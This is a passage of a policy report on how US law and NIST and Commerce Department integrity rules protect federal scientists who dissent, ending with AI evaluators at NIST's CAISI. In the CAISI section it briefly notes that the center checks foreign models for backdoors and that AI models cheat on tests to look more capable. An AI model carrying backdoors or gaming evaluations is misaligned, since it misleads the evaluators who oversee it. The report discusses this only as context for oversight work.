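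Speech as a private citizen gets more protection. If the toxicologist wrote to a newspaper about a matter of public concern, a court would weigh the value of that speech against the agency's interest in working efficiently. Even when the speech is protected, the remedy may be limited. William Bush, a NASA engineer, was demoted after publicly criticizing his space center. He won his job back through the civil service system, but in *Bush v. Lucas* (1983) the Supreme Court refused to let him sue the center's director for damages, because Congress had already provided that remedy.

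The whistleblower law protects more of what employees say as part of their official duties than the Constitution does. Under the 2012 act, a disclosure made in the normal course of work could be protected if a manager acted in reprisal for it. In 2017 Congress narrowed this clause to employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, such as auditors, who must now prove that the action was a reprisal. Most scientists don't have such jobs, so they can use the ordinary test even when they report a danger in a routine memo.

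### Schedule Policy/Career

These protections apply only to employees in covered positions. The law on prohibited personnel practices, which contains the whistleblower protections, excludes posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Until recently these were mostly political jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for the government, used the same phrase in February 2026 to define a new category of career jobs. The category took effect on March 9.

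The president decides which positions go into Schedule Policy/Career. President Trump listed the first group in a June 3 order, which the White House published as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions, held by about 8,000 people. OPM had originally estimated 50,000. About 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The Commerce Department is among the five departments with the most transfers.

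Most of the titles are managerial, but Bednar also found epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists at the CDC. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) lists two deputy directors for research at NIH and a biological science administrator at NSF. A job title on the list does not mean that everyone with that title has moved into Schedule Policy/Career.

The table compares the position of these employees with that of most permanent career staff.

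| Right | Most permanent career staff | Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal against removal, demotion or a long suspension | Merit Systems Protection Board | None to the Board |
| Statutory procedure before removal for poor performance | Yes | No |
| Who handles a complaint of reprisal | Office of Special Counsel, then the Board | The employing agency |

Employees also cannot challenge the reclassification itself, according to APS News' *DHS to collect more data on travelers* (2026).

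The administration argues that senior staff who shape policy should be removable for poor work. The June order cites a finding that only a quarter of federal supervisors believe they could remove a seriously underperforming employee. Agencies still hire for these posts on merit, and OPM (2026) maintains that the rule preserves protection against whistleblower retaliation. OPM gave agencies a template for their own bans on such retaliation. *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026) lists that template alongside a sample termination notice.

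But the agency accused of reprisal now enforces the ban on reprisal. A commentary in the National Law Review objects that agency heads will judge the claims, an arrangement Congress created the Board and the Special Counsel to avoid. The objection is sound, because an EPA scientist in this category could have the same evidence as the three who won findings in 2024 but have no independent body that could order reinstatement.

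The category could also grow. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's instructions cover work as modest as "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with proposed regulations, guidance" and other unpublished proposals. Many scientists who advise regulators do such work every month. An agency head must explain in writing why a post belongs in the category, and the president must approve the move, so reclassification would be a clumsy way to punish one dissenter. Moving a whole troublesome office would be easier. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the department was looking for more posts to convert.

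### The lawsuits

Unions and advocacy groups have brought several suits. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, argues that Congress meant the exclusion only for political appointees. Plaintiffs also argue that career employees have a property interest in their jobs, which the government cannot take away without notice and a hearing. They attack OPM's reasoning as well, because 94% of more than 40,000 public comments opposed the rule and Bednar argues that OPM ignored or misrepresented many of them.

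Bednar expects these arguments to do better in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court, and suspects that the administration started with senior posts because they are the easiest to defend. PEER's case, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*, was filed in January 2025 and had no ruling on the merits as of October 19, 2026, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its docket.

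A second line of cases could matter even more. The administration has fired some employees under the president's Article II powers, which it argues civil service law cannot limit. If the courts agree, an agency could fire a scientist without first reclassifying them. In June 2026 a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such firings. Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, describes this step as reserved for the most important cases.

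District judges have been skeptical of the Trump administration's "Article II" firings. In October, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December, another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

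### The two enforcement bodies

Employees who keep their full rights still depend on the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which have lost much of their independence. In February 2025 President Trump fired Hampton Dellinger, the Special Counsel, and Cathy Harris, a member of the Board. Both had fixed terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for cause. Dellinger dropped his legal challenge in March. In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the president could remove Harris at will.

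The Board has three seats and needs two members to decide appeals from its administrative judges. It had fewer than two for about half of 2025, until the Senate confirmed a new member in October. An earlier gap lasted from 2017 to 2022 and left a backlog of more than 3,500 cases. A scientist who won before an administrative judge in those years could wait a long time for a final ruling.

OPM has also moved to take over some of the Board's work. Under one rule, OPM can find a current federal employee unsuitable, have the agency remove them, and then decide the appeal itself instead of the Board. AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, is challenging the rule (AFGE, 2026). The case was still at an early stage in autumn 2026.

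McKenzie reports that the administration plans to require all federal workers to sign a secrecy agreement covering "confidential" information. Under the 2012 act, such an agreement must state that it does not override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, and managers may not enforce one without that statement. Staff who do not know this may not report wrongdoing after signing.

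### Probationary staff and contractors

New employees usually serve a probationary period of one or two years, with very limited rights to appeal a dismissal. The whistleblower law covers them from the first day, as well as job applicants, so a new statistician who reports falsified data can complain to the Special Counsel. Proving reprisal is harder for probationers, because an agency needs little reason to dismiss them. Under an executive order of April 2025, most probationers lose their jobs automatically unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. A manager could therefore punish dissent by not requesting the certification.

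The mass firings of early 2025 showed how exposed probationary employees are to dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025) reported that Judge William Alsup found OPM had unlawfully directed agencies to fire thousands of these employees. He did not order their reinstatement, but he did order agencies to correct personnel files that blamed the firings on performance. The government appealed, and by the autumn of 2026 the appeals court had heard the case but not ruled.

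A different statute protects contractors when they report gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, an abuse of authority or legal violation connected with one, gross waste, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must report it to certain recipients, such as Congress, an inspector general, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, but not the press. The agency's inspector general investigates complaints of reprisal, and the agency head decides them. The contractor can then sue in federal court.

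Section 110 on censorship applies only to federal employees and applicants. To be protected, a contractor who discovered that an official had deleted a cancer finding would have to report the deletion as a danger to health or a breach connected with the contract.

### The proposed Scientific Integrity Act

The Scientific Integrity Act would write into law much of what agencies now promise only in policies. Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Brian Schatz have sponsored versions of it in several Congresses. The bill would forbid officials to suppress, alter or delay scientific findings without a scientific reason, or to coerce scientists into changing them. Agencies that fund, conduct or oversee research would have to adopt integrity policies, appoint a career official to oversee those policies, and set up a process for resolving disputes that includes an appeal.

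Two effects would matter most to a dissenter. A president could no longer abolish the core protections by executive order, as happened to the policies written under the 2023 framework. Suppressing a finding would also plainly violate a law, so an employee who reported it would not have to prove a danger to the public or argue that a policy counts as a rule.

The bill would do less to protect honest disagreement, because it leaves the design of the dispute process largely to each agency. An agency could comply without offering the independent panel that the NRC uses. The bill also would not restore the Board's jurisdiction over employees in Schedule Policy/Career. Those employees would have a stronger law to cite, but their own agency would still judge their complaints of reprisal.

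The House science committee approved an earlier version of the Scientific Integrity Act in 2019 with votes from both parties, but Congress has never passed the bill. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Urge Congress to Institute Scientific Integrity Protections for Federal Scientists* (2025) asked supporters to lobby for the current version. That version will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

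## Scientific integrity rules at the Commerce Department and NIST

NIST scientists work under two sets of integrity rules, NIST's own and the Commerce Department's. NIST's order forbids managers from coercing scientists into changing their findings or opinions, but it has no procedure for resolving honest disagreements. The department weakened its rules in August 2026 by deleting its ban on political interference.

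### From one page to seventeen

NIST's first scientific integrity policy was one page long. Director Patrick Gallagher signed it on December 16, 2011, a year after Holdren's guidance to agencies. NIST (2011) promised a culture that would keep research free from pressures that have no place in science, including people's own loyalties and beliefs. Gallagher left the procedures to the associate director for laboratory programs, one of NIST's most senior managers.

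NIST's order of March 2019 added detail. It referred staff to a dictionary of philosophy and a textbook by Carl Hempel for a definition of science. It allowed belief in a well-supported theory to constrain research, as long as nobody used that belief to prevent tests of the theory. It treated distorting, concealing or suppressing valid research as a violation, whether a manager or another scientist did it. It also promised that people who raised concerns about the integrity of NIST's work would not suffer retribution. But it named no integrity officer and did not explain how to resolve concerns.

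NIST issued version 3 of the order, *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), on March 12 of that year. Anne Andrews, the bureau's scientific integrity officer, had revised the 17-page text to meet Biden's 2021 memorandum and then again after comments from OSTP. The order covers employees, political appointees, interns, advisory committee members and NIST associates, a large group that includes guest researchers.

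### What version 3 forbids

NIST defines inappropriate influence as an attempt to shape scientific work, or its communication or use, "against well-accepted scientific methods and theories without scientific justification". This could happen when NIST certifies reference materials, which are samples with known properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. For example, it would be inappropriate influence if a NIST chemist measured the lead in a soil sample and a manager wanted the certificate to show a narrower error range than the data support because a manufacturer had asked for one.

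On a strict reading, an act meets this definition only if it fails both tests. If the manager held the certificate back for six months without giving a reason, the delay would have no scientific justification, but it would not clearly go against any scientific method. A separate clause covers such cases by forbidding censorship, unreasonable delay and suppression when NIST reviews and clears scientific work for release.

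NIST classes inappropriate influence as political interference if political officials are responsible for it, if the motive is political, or if someone wants a partisan, ideological or regional advantage. The regional criterion is unusual. It would cover a NIST manager who softened a finding about a product to please a senator from the state where it is made.

NIST's leaders and political appointees may still set research priorities, but they may not use that power to suppress findings that could affect someone's interests. A director could therefore end the soil program to save money but not to hide the lead figure. Whether the decision breaks the rule depends on the director's motive, which an outsider would find hard to prove without emails or a witness.

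Version 3 also requires NIST to prevent supervisors and other leaders from "intimidating or coercing" scientists to alter data, findings or professional opinions. Another clause bars officials, including press officers, from even asking scientists to change how they present findings if the change could make the account less objective or accurate.

The ban on coercion is the closest the order comes to protecting dissent. If the chemist believes that a colleague's error range is too narrow, managers are not allowed to coerce the chemist into agreeing. But they can leave the certificate unchanged, and the order doesn't require them to explain why.

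### Reviewing documents and speaking in public

NIST must offer scientists the chance to review the scientific content of a proposed document if it relies significantly on their research, names them as an author, or represents their scientific opinion. This helps catch mistakes before publication, but scientists cannot veto the document. The order does not state what happens if a scientist objects and the document's author disagrees.

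The option also depends on whose work is in the document. The chemist who measured the lead could review a press release about the sample, but a statistician who spotted the faulty error range and had no part in the research could not insist on seeing it.

NIST scientists may discuss their findings with reporters in their official capacity, but they need prior approval for official statements that could be construed as a judgment or recommendation on any federal policy. The chemist could therefore tell a reporter that the certified range is too narrow for reliable soil tests, but would need approval to add that EPA should tighten its lead limits. The restriction is reasonable for a bureau that doesn't regulate, though "could be construed" is vague enough to make a cautious press officer refuse more than necessary.

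Scientists may express their own views in a personal capacity if they do not use NIST logos or email accounts and make clear that they do not speak for NIST. They must still follow ethics rules.

### No step for an honest disagreement

The order sets out no procedure for handling a differing scientific opinion. The phrase "differences of opinion" appears only where NIST explains that such differences are not research misconduct. NIST does require mechanisms for resolving one kind of dispute, over whether a proposed interview or similar publicity should go ahead.

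NIST handles complaints under a separate procedure, PR 5101.01, *Reporting and Resolving Allegations Regarding Violations of Scientific Integrity*, which it updated in 2024. Under the order, this procedure applies only to allegations. The integrity officer makes an initial assessment and oversees the response. The associate director for laboratory programs decides the case or delegates it to another executive with relevant expertise. The associate director also appoints the integrity officer, who reports to that office. Complaints about leaders in the NIST director's office go to the Commerce Department's integrity officer or to an outside organization.

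The chemist could ask the integrity officer for advice before filing anything. NIST encourages this, and the officer can suggest another part of the agency that might resolve the problem. However, the order doesn't name an office responsible for resolving purely technical disagreements.

The omission is a little surprising, because the 2023 model policy directed agencies to develop a mechanism for differing opinions and NIST took much of its order from that policy. Andrews also co-chaired the interagency subcommittee on scientific integrity. MacKinney rated NIST red on differing opinions in 2020, and the text of version 3 would have given little reason to change that rating four years later.

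Another experiment can often settle a research dispute, so NIST could argue that it needs a differing professional opinion procedure less than a regulator does. That argument is weaker for certificates and test reports, which have to give one official result by a certain date.

### One allegation, dismissed as a difference of opinion

The best evidence of how NIST treats disagreement is an allegation it dismissed as "a difference of scientific opinion rather than a violation of scientific integrity". *NIST Scientific Integrity Program* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024), the bureau's annual report, counted only that allegation and two questions about procedure between June 2022 and September 2023.

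This was probably the right result under the rules, but the report does not mention any further step, such as a technical review or a written reply on the science. An NRC employee whose complaint turned out to be a technical disagreement could have refiled it as a differing professional opinion, but NIST's integrity rules provided no other procedure for such a complaint.

In their next report, covering the year to September 2024, Andrews and Zwolak described five concerns:

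- Two people suspected undue influence behind delays in approvals. NIST found that there were delays but that undue influence had not caused them.
- Two raised questions about authorship, which the integrity officer handled through advice.
- One suspected plagiarism. NIST concluded that it was an honest error and gave the whole work section additional education.

In 28 months, the integrity officer at NIST, which has about 8,000 employees and associates, received six allegations or concerns and confirmed no violations. NIST may have very little interference, which is plausible for a laboratory that issues no regulations. Staff may also not have known where to complain.

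### What staff told NIST in 2023

The results of NIST's May 2023 staff survey support the second explanation. Half of the respondents learned from the survey that NIST had a scientific integrity policy. Only about a quarter had read the policy, and 73% did not know how to report a violation. About 71% said they would take a concern to their supervisor, and 16% said they would take it to the integrity officer or the equivalent officer for research conduct.

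Respondents were much more positive about the culture around them. The table gives the share who agreed with statements relevant to dissent.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scientists know they are protected from coercion to alter data or findings | 86% |
| I have the right to review, correct and approve NIST documents that rely on my work | About 80% |
| I can openly express scientific opinions about NIST's work, in my official capacity, without fear of retaliation | 75% |
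| My managers consistently stand behind staff who take defensible but controversial positions | 46% |
| I can accurately predict how long it will take to clear a scientific paper | 27% |

Only about 7% disagreed that managers stand behind controversial positions, while almost 35% had no basis to judge, perhaps because many NIST scientists have never seen a colleague take such a position. The belief about document review was too optimistic, because the 2019 order then in force did not mention such a right. Version 3 later gave scientists the option to review documents but not to approve them.

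These figures may not represent all staff, because only 10.9% of federal employees and 0.7% of associates responded. Staff with strong feelings in either direction may have been more likely to answer, and the survey provides almost no information about associates, who outnumber the employees.

The written comments were less positive. In 10 of the 80 comments on the integrity policy, respondents complained that NIST had unwritten rules that went against it, and in three they described bad experiences of reporting a problem. Some respondents reported that supervisors who had contributed nothing to a paper had demanded authorship. One had lost trust in NIST after seeing several reports of misconduct ignored.

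The survey also made it hard for respondents to say they were reluctant to report a violation. They had to choose where they would report one, and could only say they would not by writing it under "other", as seven people did. NIST added an option to its 2025 survey form for people who do not feel comfortable reporting. It also added ten questions testing knowledge of the gold standard tenets, but none about what staff do when they disagree with a NIST result.

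### Which version applies?

NIST amended version 3 of its scientific integrity policy on January 30, 2025, to remove wording that conflicted with one of Trump's first executive orders. The document lists no later revision and still describes protection from inappropriate influence as a hallmark of scientific integrity. NIST's web page on the program, last updated in August 2025, omits that statement from its definition, although another copy of the page includes it. The omission does not change the policy, but busy scientists often read only the web page.

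A larger doubt is whether version 3 is still in force. Executive Order 14303 directed agencies to return to their integrity policies of January 19, 2021, until they had written new ones. At NIST, this would mean the 2019 order, which has no option to review documents and no explicit ban on coercing professional opinions. Yet the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) describes NIST as updating its directives to add the nine tenets, not as returning to the 2019 order. A scientist who relied on version 3 in a dispute could therefore face the objection that the executive order had already displaced it.

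In its section of the plan, NIST promises training on "questioning findings". It also proposes measures of progress, including the share of papers that are free to read with full data and the number of partnerships with other organizations. None of the measures would show whether staff questioned a finding or whether anyone answered them.

### The department's order of January 2025

The Commerce Department's integrity order, DAO 216-23, has applied to all its bureaus, including the Census Bureau and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The department revised it on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office, with help from a working group that included Andrews.

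NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) reports that the January 2025 version of the department's rule banned attempts to shape scientific work against accepted methods "or without scientific justification". The "or" made the department's ban broader than NIST's. A manager who held back the soil certificate for no scientific reason would have broken the department's rule even if they violated no accepted method.

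The order had little practical effect because the Department of Commerce paused it within months. In its August 2025 plan, the department noted that the order required an integrity officer in every bureau and promoted diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in hiring and data. The diversity provisions conflicted with the new administration's policy, but the department did not explain in the plan what was wrong with having integrity officers. It expected to have a replacement for the order by the end of 2025 but did not have one until August 19, 2026.

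### What the August 2026 revision cut

NPR compared the two versions and found that the department had removed:

- the ban on interfering with scientific work against accepted methods or without scientific justification
- the commitment that nobody would suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes
- the commitment to independent review of facilities and methods
- the description of protection from inappropriate influence as a hallmark of scientific integrity

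The revised DAO 216-23 still prohibits "violations of Scientific Integrity" and defines scientific integrity as professional practice, ethical behavior, honesty, objectivity and transparency. The definition covers people who manage, use or communicate science, and the order applies to political appointees. An appointee who ordered staff to put a false figure in a report would almost certainly violate the order. A delay would be harder to challenge because the complainant would have to show that it was dishonest or unprofessional. Delay is also harder to challenge under Executive Order 14303.

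The revision came one day after the Census Bureau published an unsigned report on voting by noncitizens, written by a team with ties to a think tank that former Trump officials founded. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, told NPR that the department may have changed the policy to fit its own conduct. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because the department had announced a year earlier that it was replacing the order.

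Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, said the change removed the safeguards against political interference in the department's statistics and science. This is truer of NIST than of the Census Bureau, because a federal regulation requires statistical agencies to produce data that is impartial and "free from undue influence", and a department order cannot repeal it. NIST is not a statistical agency, so its scientists must rely on NIST's own order for similar protection.

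### How the department handles a complaint

The secretary of commerce chooses a senior employee as the department's scientific integrity officer, who reports to the deputy secretary. If the secretary does not choose anyone, the deputy secretary or a designee does the job. The order does not require the officer to be a career employee or to have scientific training.

A complaint must be in writing. It should name the people accused, set out the facts, list documents and any witnesses, and disclose the complainant's conflicts of interest. The table shows the time limits for a complaint received on September 1, 2026, assuming each step takes the full time allowed and the officer forms a committee as soon as the assessment ends.

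| Step | Limit in calendar days | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity officer assesses the complaint | 14 | September 15, 2026 |
| Committee investigates | 120 | January 13, 2027 |
| Committee reports its findings | 30 | February 12, 2027 |
| Integrity officer makes the final determination | 7 | February 19, 2027 |

The whole process would take 171 days, but it could take longer because the order sets no deadline for forming the committee and no penalty for missing its other deadlines.

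The officer selects all five members of the committee: a senior employee as chair, a lawyer, and three experts in the subject. At least one expert should come from a different bureau. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and a majority must agree on the findings. The committee only makes recommendations, and the officer makes the final determination. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that the new system leaves many opportunities to put pressure on staff. The order gives some support to this worry, because every committee member works for the department and the officer answers to its second most senior official.

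The experts are a strength, however. A complaint about the soil certificate would go before three people who understood measurement, whereas most members of the FDA board in the eteplirsen case were not experts on the disputed science.

If the officer closes a complaint at the assessment stage, both sides must receive the reasons. The complainant cannot appeal at any stage, though employees who face discipline can use the normal grievance process. The order limits disclosure of identities during an investigation, but this limit does not apply to the findings after a final determination. The order does not itself ban reprisal and refers only to the Whistleblower Protection Act, which does not cover most technical disagreements.

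### Correcting an honest mistake

The committee can find a violation, no violation, or honest error. A finding of honest error clears the accused person, but the department must still correct the scientific information and tell the appropriate audiences. NIST's order also requires corrections, but the department's version is clearer because it explicitly covers honest errors.

This could help a dissenter. If the committee agreed that the soil certificate contained an arithmetic error, the certificate would have to change even though nobody had behaved badly. But the chemist would first have to accuse a named colleague of misconduct or a violation of scientific integrity. The officer could also close the case after 14 days if the complaint described only a mistake, since an honest error does not violate the order.

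DAO 216-23 would be less useful in a dispute about judgment. If two competent chemists chose different statistical methods and got different error ranges, neither range would be an error in the ordinary sense, and the order would not require anyone to choose between them. The order also contains nothing about dissenting viewpoints, whereas the Energy Department told its staff to help dissenting views circulate.

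### NIST's procedure or the department's?

NIST normally handles its own scientific integrity complaints. The Commerce Department's committee handles cases only from bureaus without an established procedure. Bureaus that have one investigate and decide their own cases, and they send the department's integrity officer confidential reports twice a year.

The department's order overrides a bureau's rules when the two conflict. Bureau rules may not conflict with DAO 216-23, Executive Order 14303 or OSTP's guidance on gold standard science unless the law requires it. The department's integrity officer is responsible for checking bureau rules for conflicts.

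NIST's ban on political interference should survive a check for conflicts with department policy. The department dropped its own ban but did not bar its bureaus from having one, and employees can follow NIST's stricter rule without breaking the department's. NIST's system for deciding cases is more vulnerable. Executive Order 14303 puts a senior appointee in charge of handling violations, but at NIST the associate director for laboratory programs decides cases. That official serves as chief science officer, a role that must go to a career employee. The department could treat this as a conflict and require a political appointee to oversee the process.

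The department's integrity officer must refer a complaint to the inspector general if it concerns someone directly supervised by the secretary's or deputy secretary's office. This probably includes the NIST director, who is also an under secretary of commerce. The wording does not clearly cover the secretary or deputy secretary personally, although complainants would have the most reason to want an outside investigation of those two officials.

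### The companion order, DAO 216-27

The Department of Commerce issued a new order, DAO 216-27, on the day it revised DAO 216-23, according to its *Updates*. The new order's title begins *Establishing Gold Standard Science in the Department of Commerce*. The 2025 plan had promised an order that would formalize the nine tenets, require training, and set up oversight and annual audits.

DAO 216-23 and DAO 216-27 probably share some text. The section on the integrity officer in DAO 216-23 includes a statement that it mirrors a section of DAO 216-23 itself. The drafters probably copied that statement from another document, most likely DAO 216-27. If so, the same officer probably oversees both orders.

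DAO 216-27 is also the most likely place for the three clauses on dissent that the President asked agencies to adopt in Executive Order 14303, since DAO 216-23 does not contain them. Those clauses alone would not give a NIST scientist a procedure for raising a dissent.

### Hurricane Dorian

NOAA had a detailed scientific integrity policy in 2019, when the Commerce Department severely tested it. On September 1, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was one of the states likely to be hit harder than expected. The Birmingham office of the National Weather Service, which is part of NOAA, soon tweeted that Alabama would see no impacts. On September 4, Trump displayed a forecast map on which someone had extended the storm's possible path into Alabama with a black marker. On September 6, NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticizing the Birmingham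 office for speaking in absolute terms that did not match the forecast probabilities.

The criticism had a small scientific basis. Some forecasts had shown a slight chance of tropical-storm-force winds in part of Alabama, so a careful forecaster might have said "very unlikely" instead of "no". If another forecaster had made this point at a staff meeting, it would have been a differing scientific opinion. But NOAA's leadership issued the statement after the White House had complained to the department, and it publicly undercut forecasters who had been trying to calm people.

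NOAA's scientific integrity order includes a code of conduct for scientists, a code of ethics for their managers, and a handbook for resolving allegations. Craig McLean, then the acting chief scientist, told staff that he would pursue possible violations of the policy. NOAA brought in the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organization that advises government, to examine the complaints.

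The academy's report, which NOAA released in June 2020, found that acting administrator Neil Jacobs and former communications director Julie Kay Roberts had violated the policy intentionally, knowingly or in reckless disregard of it. One of their main failings was to leave the Birmingham forecasters out of drafting a statement about the forecasters' own work. NIST's option to review documents addresses the same problem.

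Neither official faced discipline. Roberts had left NOAA, and Jacobs was still running it. Officials elsewhere in the department had been closely involved, but the policy did not apply to them, so the academy could not hold them responsible under it. The department's inspector general could examine their role, and reported in July 2020 that the department had led a flawed process and given the Weather Service too little say. But an inspector general can only investigate and recommend, and the officials in charge decide on discipline.

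That October, The New York Times reported that McLean had lost the post of acting chief scientist after asking new political appointees to acknowledge the integrity policy. Jacobs returned in 2025 as NOAA's Senate-confirmed administrator.

The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund and the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law (2021) told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that integrity policies had failed to prevent widespread violations. They cited a tracker that listed 496 government actions against science since November 2016, but that total includes state and local actions, which federal policies could not have prevented. The Dorian case supports their argument better than the tracker does, because the agency's top official kept his job even though the policy worked as written and an independent panel found a serious violation.

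The department's 2026 order would change how a similar complaint is handled. It expressly covers political appointees across the department, and allegations against the secretary's aides, and probably against the head of NOAA, would go to the inspector general. Forecasters could no longer cite a department-wide ban on altering findings for political purposes. They would have to argue that the statement was dishonest or lacked objectivity, and those who wrote it could reply that they had only corrected an overconfident tweet.

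## Whether AI safety staff at NIST could put technical dissent on record

The NIST staff who test advanced AI models can put a technical objection in writing, but no rule at NIST or the Commerce Department requires anyone to answer it. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit that examines models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. NIST's scientific integrity order covers them, as it does NIST's chemists, but it does not cover the White House officials who have taken an unusual interest in what CAISI publishes.

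### What CAISI does

The Biden administration set up the unit as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at President Trump's direction. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick describing the center as a place to ask whether a model is safe and saying "we're not going to regulate it". The center was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI, but its evaluations up to summer 2026 use the name CAISI.

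According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models and checks them for backdoors. Companies can decline to take part, and the center cannot stop a model's release.

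The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have them too, but that the Commerce Department removed the details from its website in May 2026 without explanation. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that the government buys.

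The center receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says this is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer reports that the British institute has nearly six times the budget and more than three times the staff.

How well the law protects a CAISI evaluator depends on the type of job. CAISI is new, so it probably has many recent hires, who usually can't appeal a dismissal. NIST's associates may not be federal employees. A manager whose post was moved into Schedule Policy/Career could have less protection than the evaluator whose dissent the manager backed.

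CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April before the White House removed him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

### Disputes over people, words and publication

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to the AI Safety Institute, and that some had threatened to resign. They feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI causing human extinction, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano got the job the next month.

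A year later, critics complained instead that the government cared too little about safety. WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

A procedure limited to scientific disagreements would not have covered either dispute, because neither was about whether a finding was correct. The NRC's program might have covered the second, because it accepts objections to policy positions in approved documents. NIST staff who disliked either decision could complain to managers or talk to reporters.

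In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter to the White House that Executive Order 14409 had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

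CAISI has published some work since the pause, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. CAISI has released assessments of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the second jointly with the British institute. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person attempting a task. But an evaluator who objects to a finding about an American model may have no public report to correct.

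The same story said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, which it needs. The two former officials who described the arrangement withheld their names to avoid repercussions for current staff. Their anonymity is weak evidence of how often CAISI staff suffer for speaking up, but it suggests that people close to the center think it could happen.

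The following four hypothetical cases apply NIST's 2024 integrity order, the Commerce Department's order and whistleblower law to disputes a CAISI evaluator could plausibly face.

### Hypothetical 1: the test understates a model's abilities

Suppose CAISI gives a model one attempt at each of 50 hacking tasks, and the model solves 10. An evaluator objects that a real attacker would let the model try again. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so it would solve about 45 of the 50. Both results are right, but a reader who sees only the first will think the model is much less dangerous.

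Experts can honestly disagree about which number belongs in the summary. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyze the results, which would at least disclose the assumption behind the number. CAISI has also written about AI models that cheat on tests, which can cause the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is.

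The evaluator can raise the point with the team, a supervisor, and in the technical review before release. The integrity officer can give advice. The manager responsible for the report makes the decision and does not have to reply in writing. A formal complaint would probably fail, since NIST has dismissed one allegation as a difference of scientific opinion. NIST requires reasonable efforts to correct inaccuracies in the scientific record, but that requirement does not apply here because "10 out of 50" is accurate.

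The evaluator's best argument may be that the gold standard order requires employees to document uncertainty. That argument could still fail, because the agency head decides how far the order applies to national security matters.

### Hypothetical 2: an appointee orders a finding removed

Suppose an evaluator's draft report states that an American company's model gave useful help with a difficult step in making a nerve agent. A political appointee orders the sentence removed because the company is about to sell shares to the public. This is political interference under NIST's order, and the evaluator can file a scientific integrity complaint.

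Who rules on a complaint about an appointee depends on where the appointee works. NIST normally rules on its own cases, but a complaint about Raman, who runs both NIST and CAISI, would probably go to the Commerce Department or an outside organization. Under DAO 216-23, a complaint about an aide to the commerce secretary would go to the inspector general.

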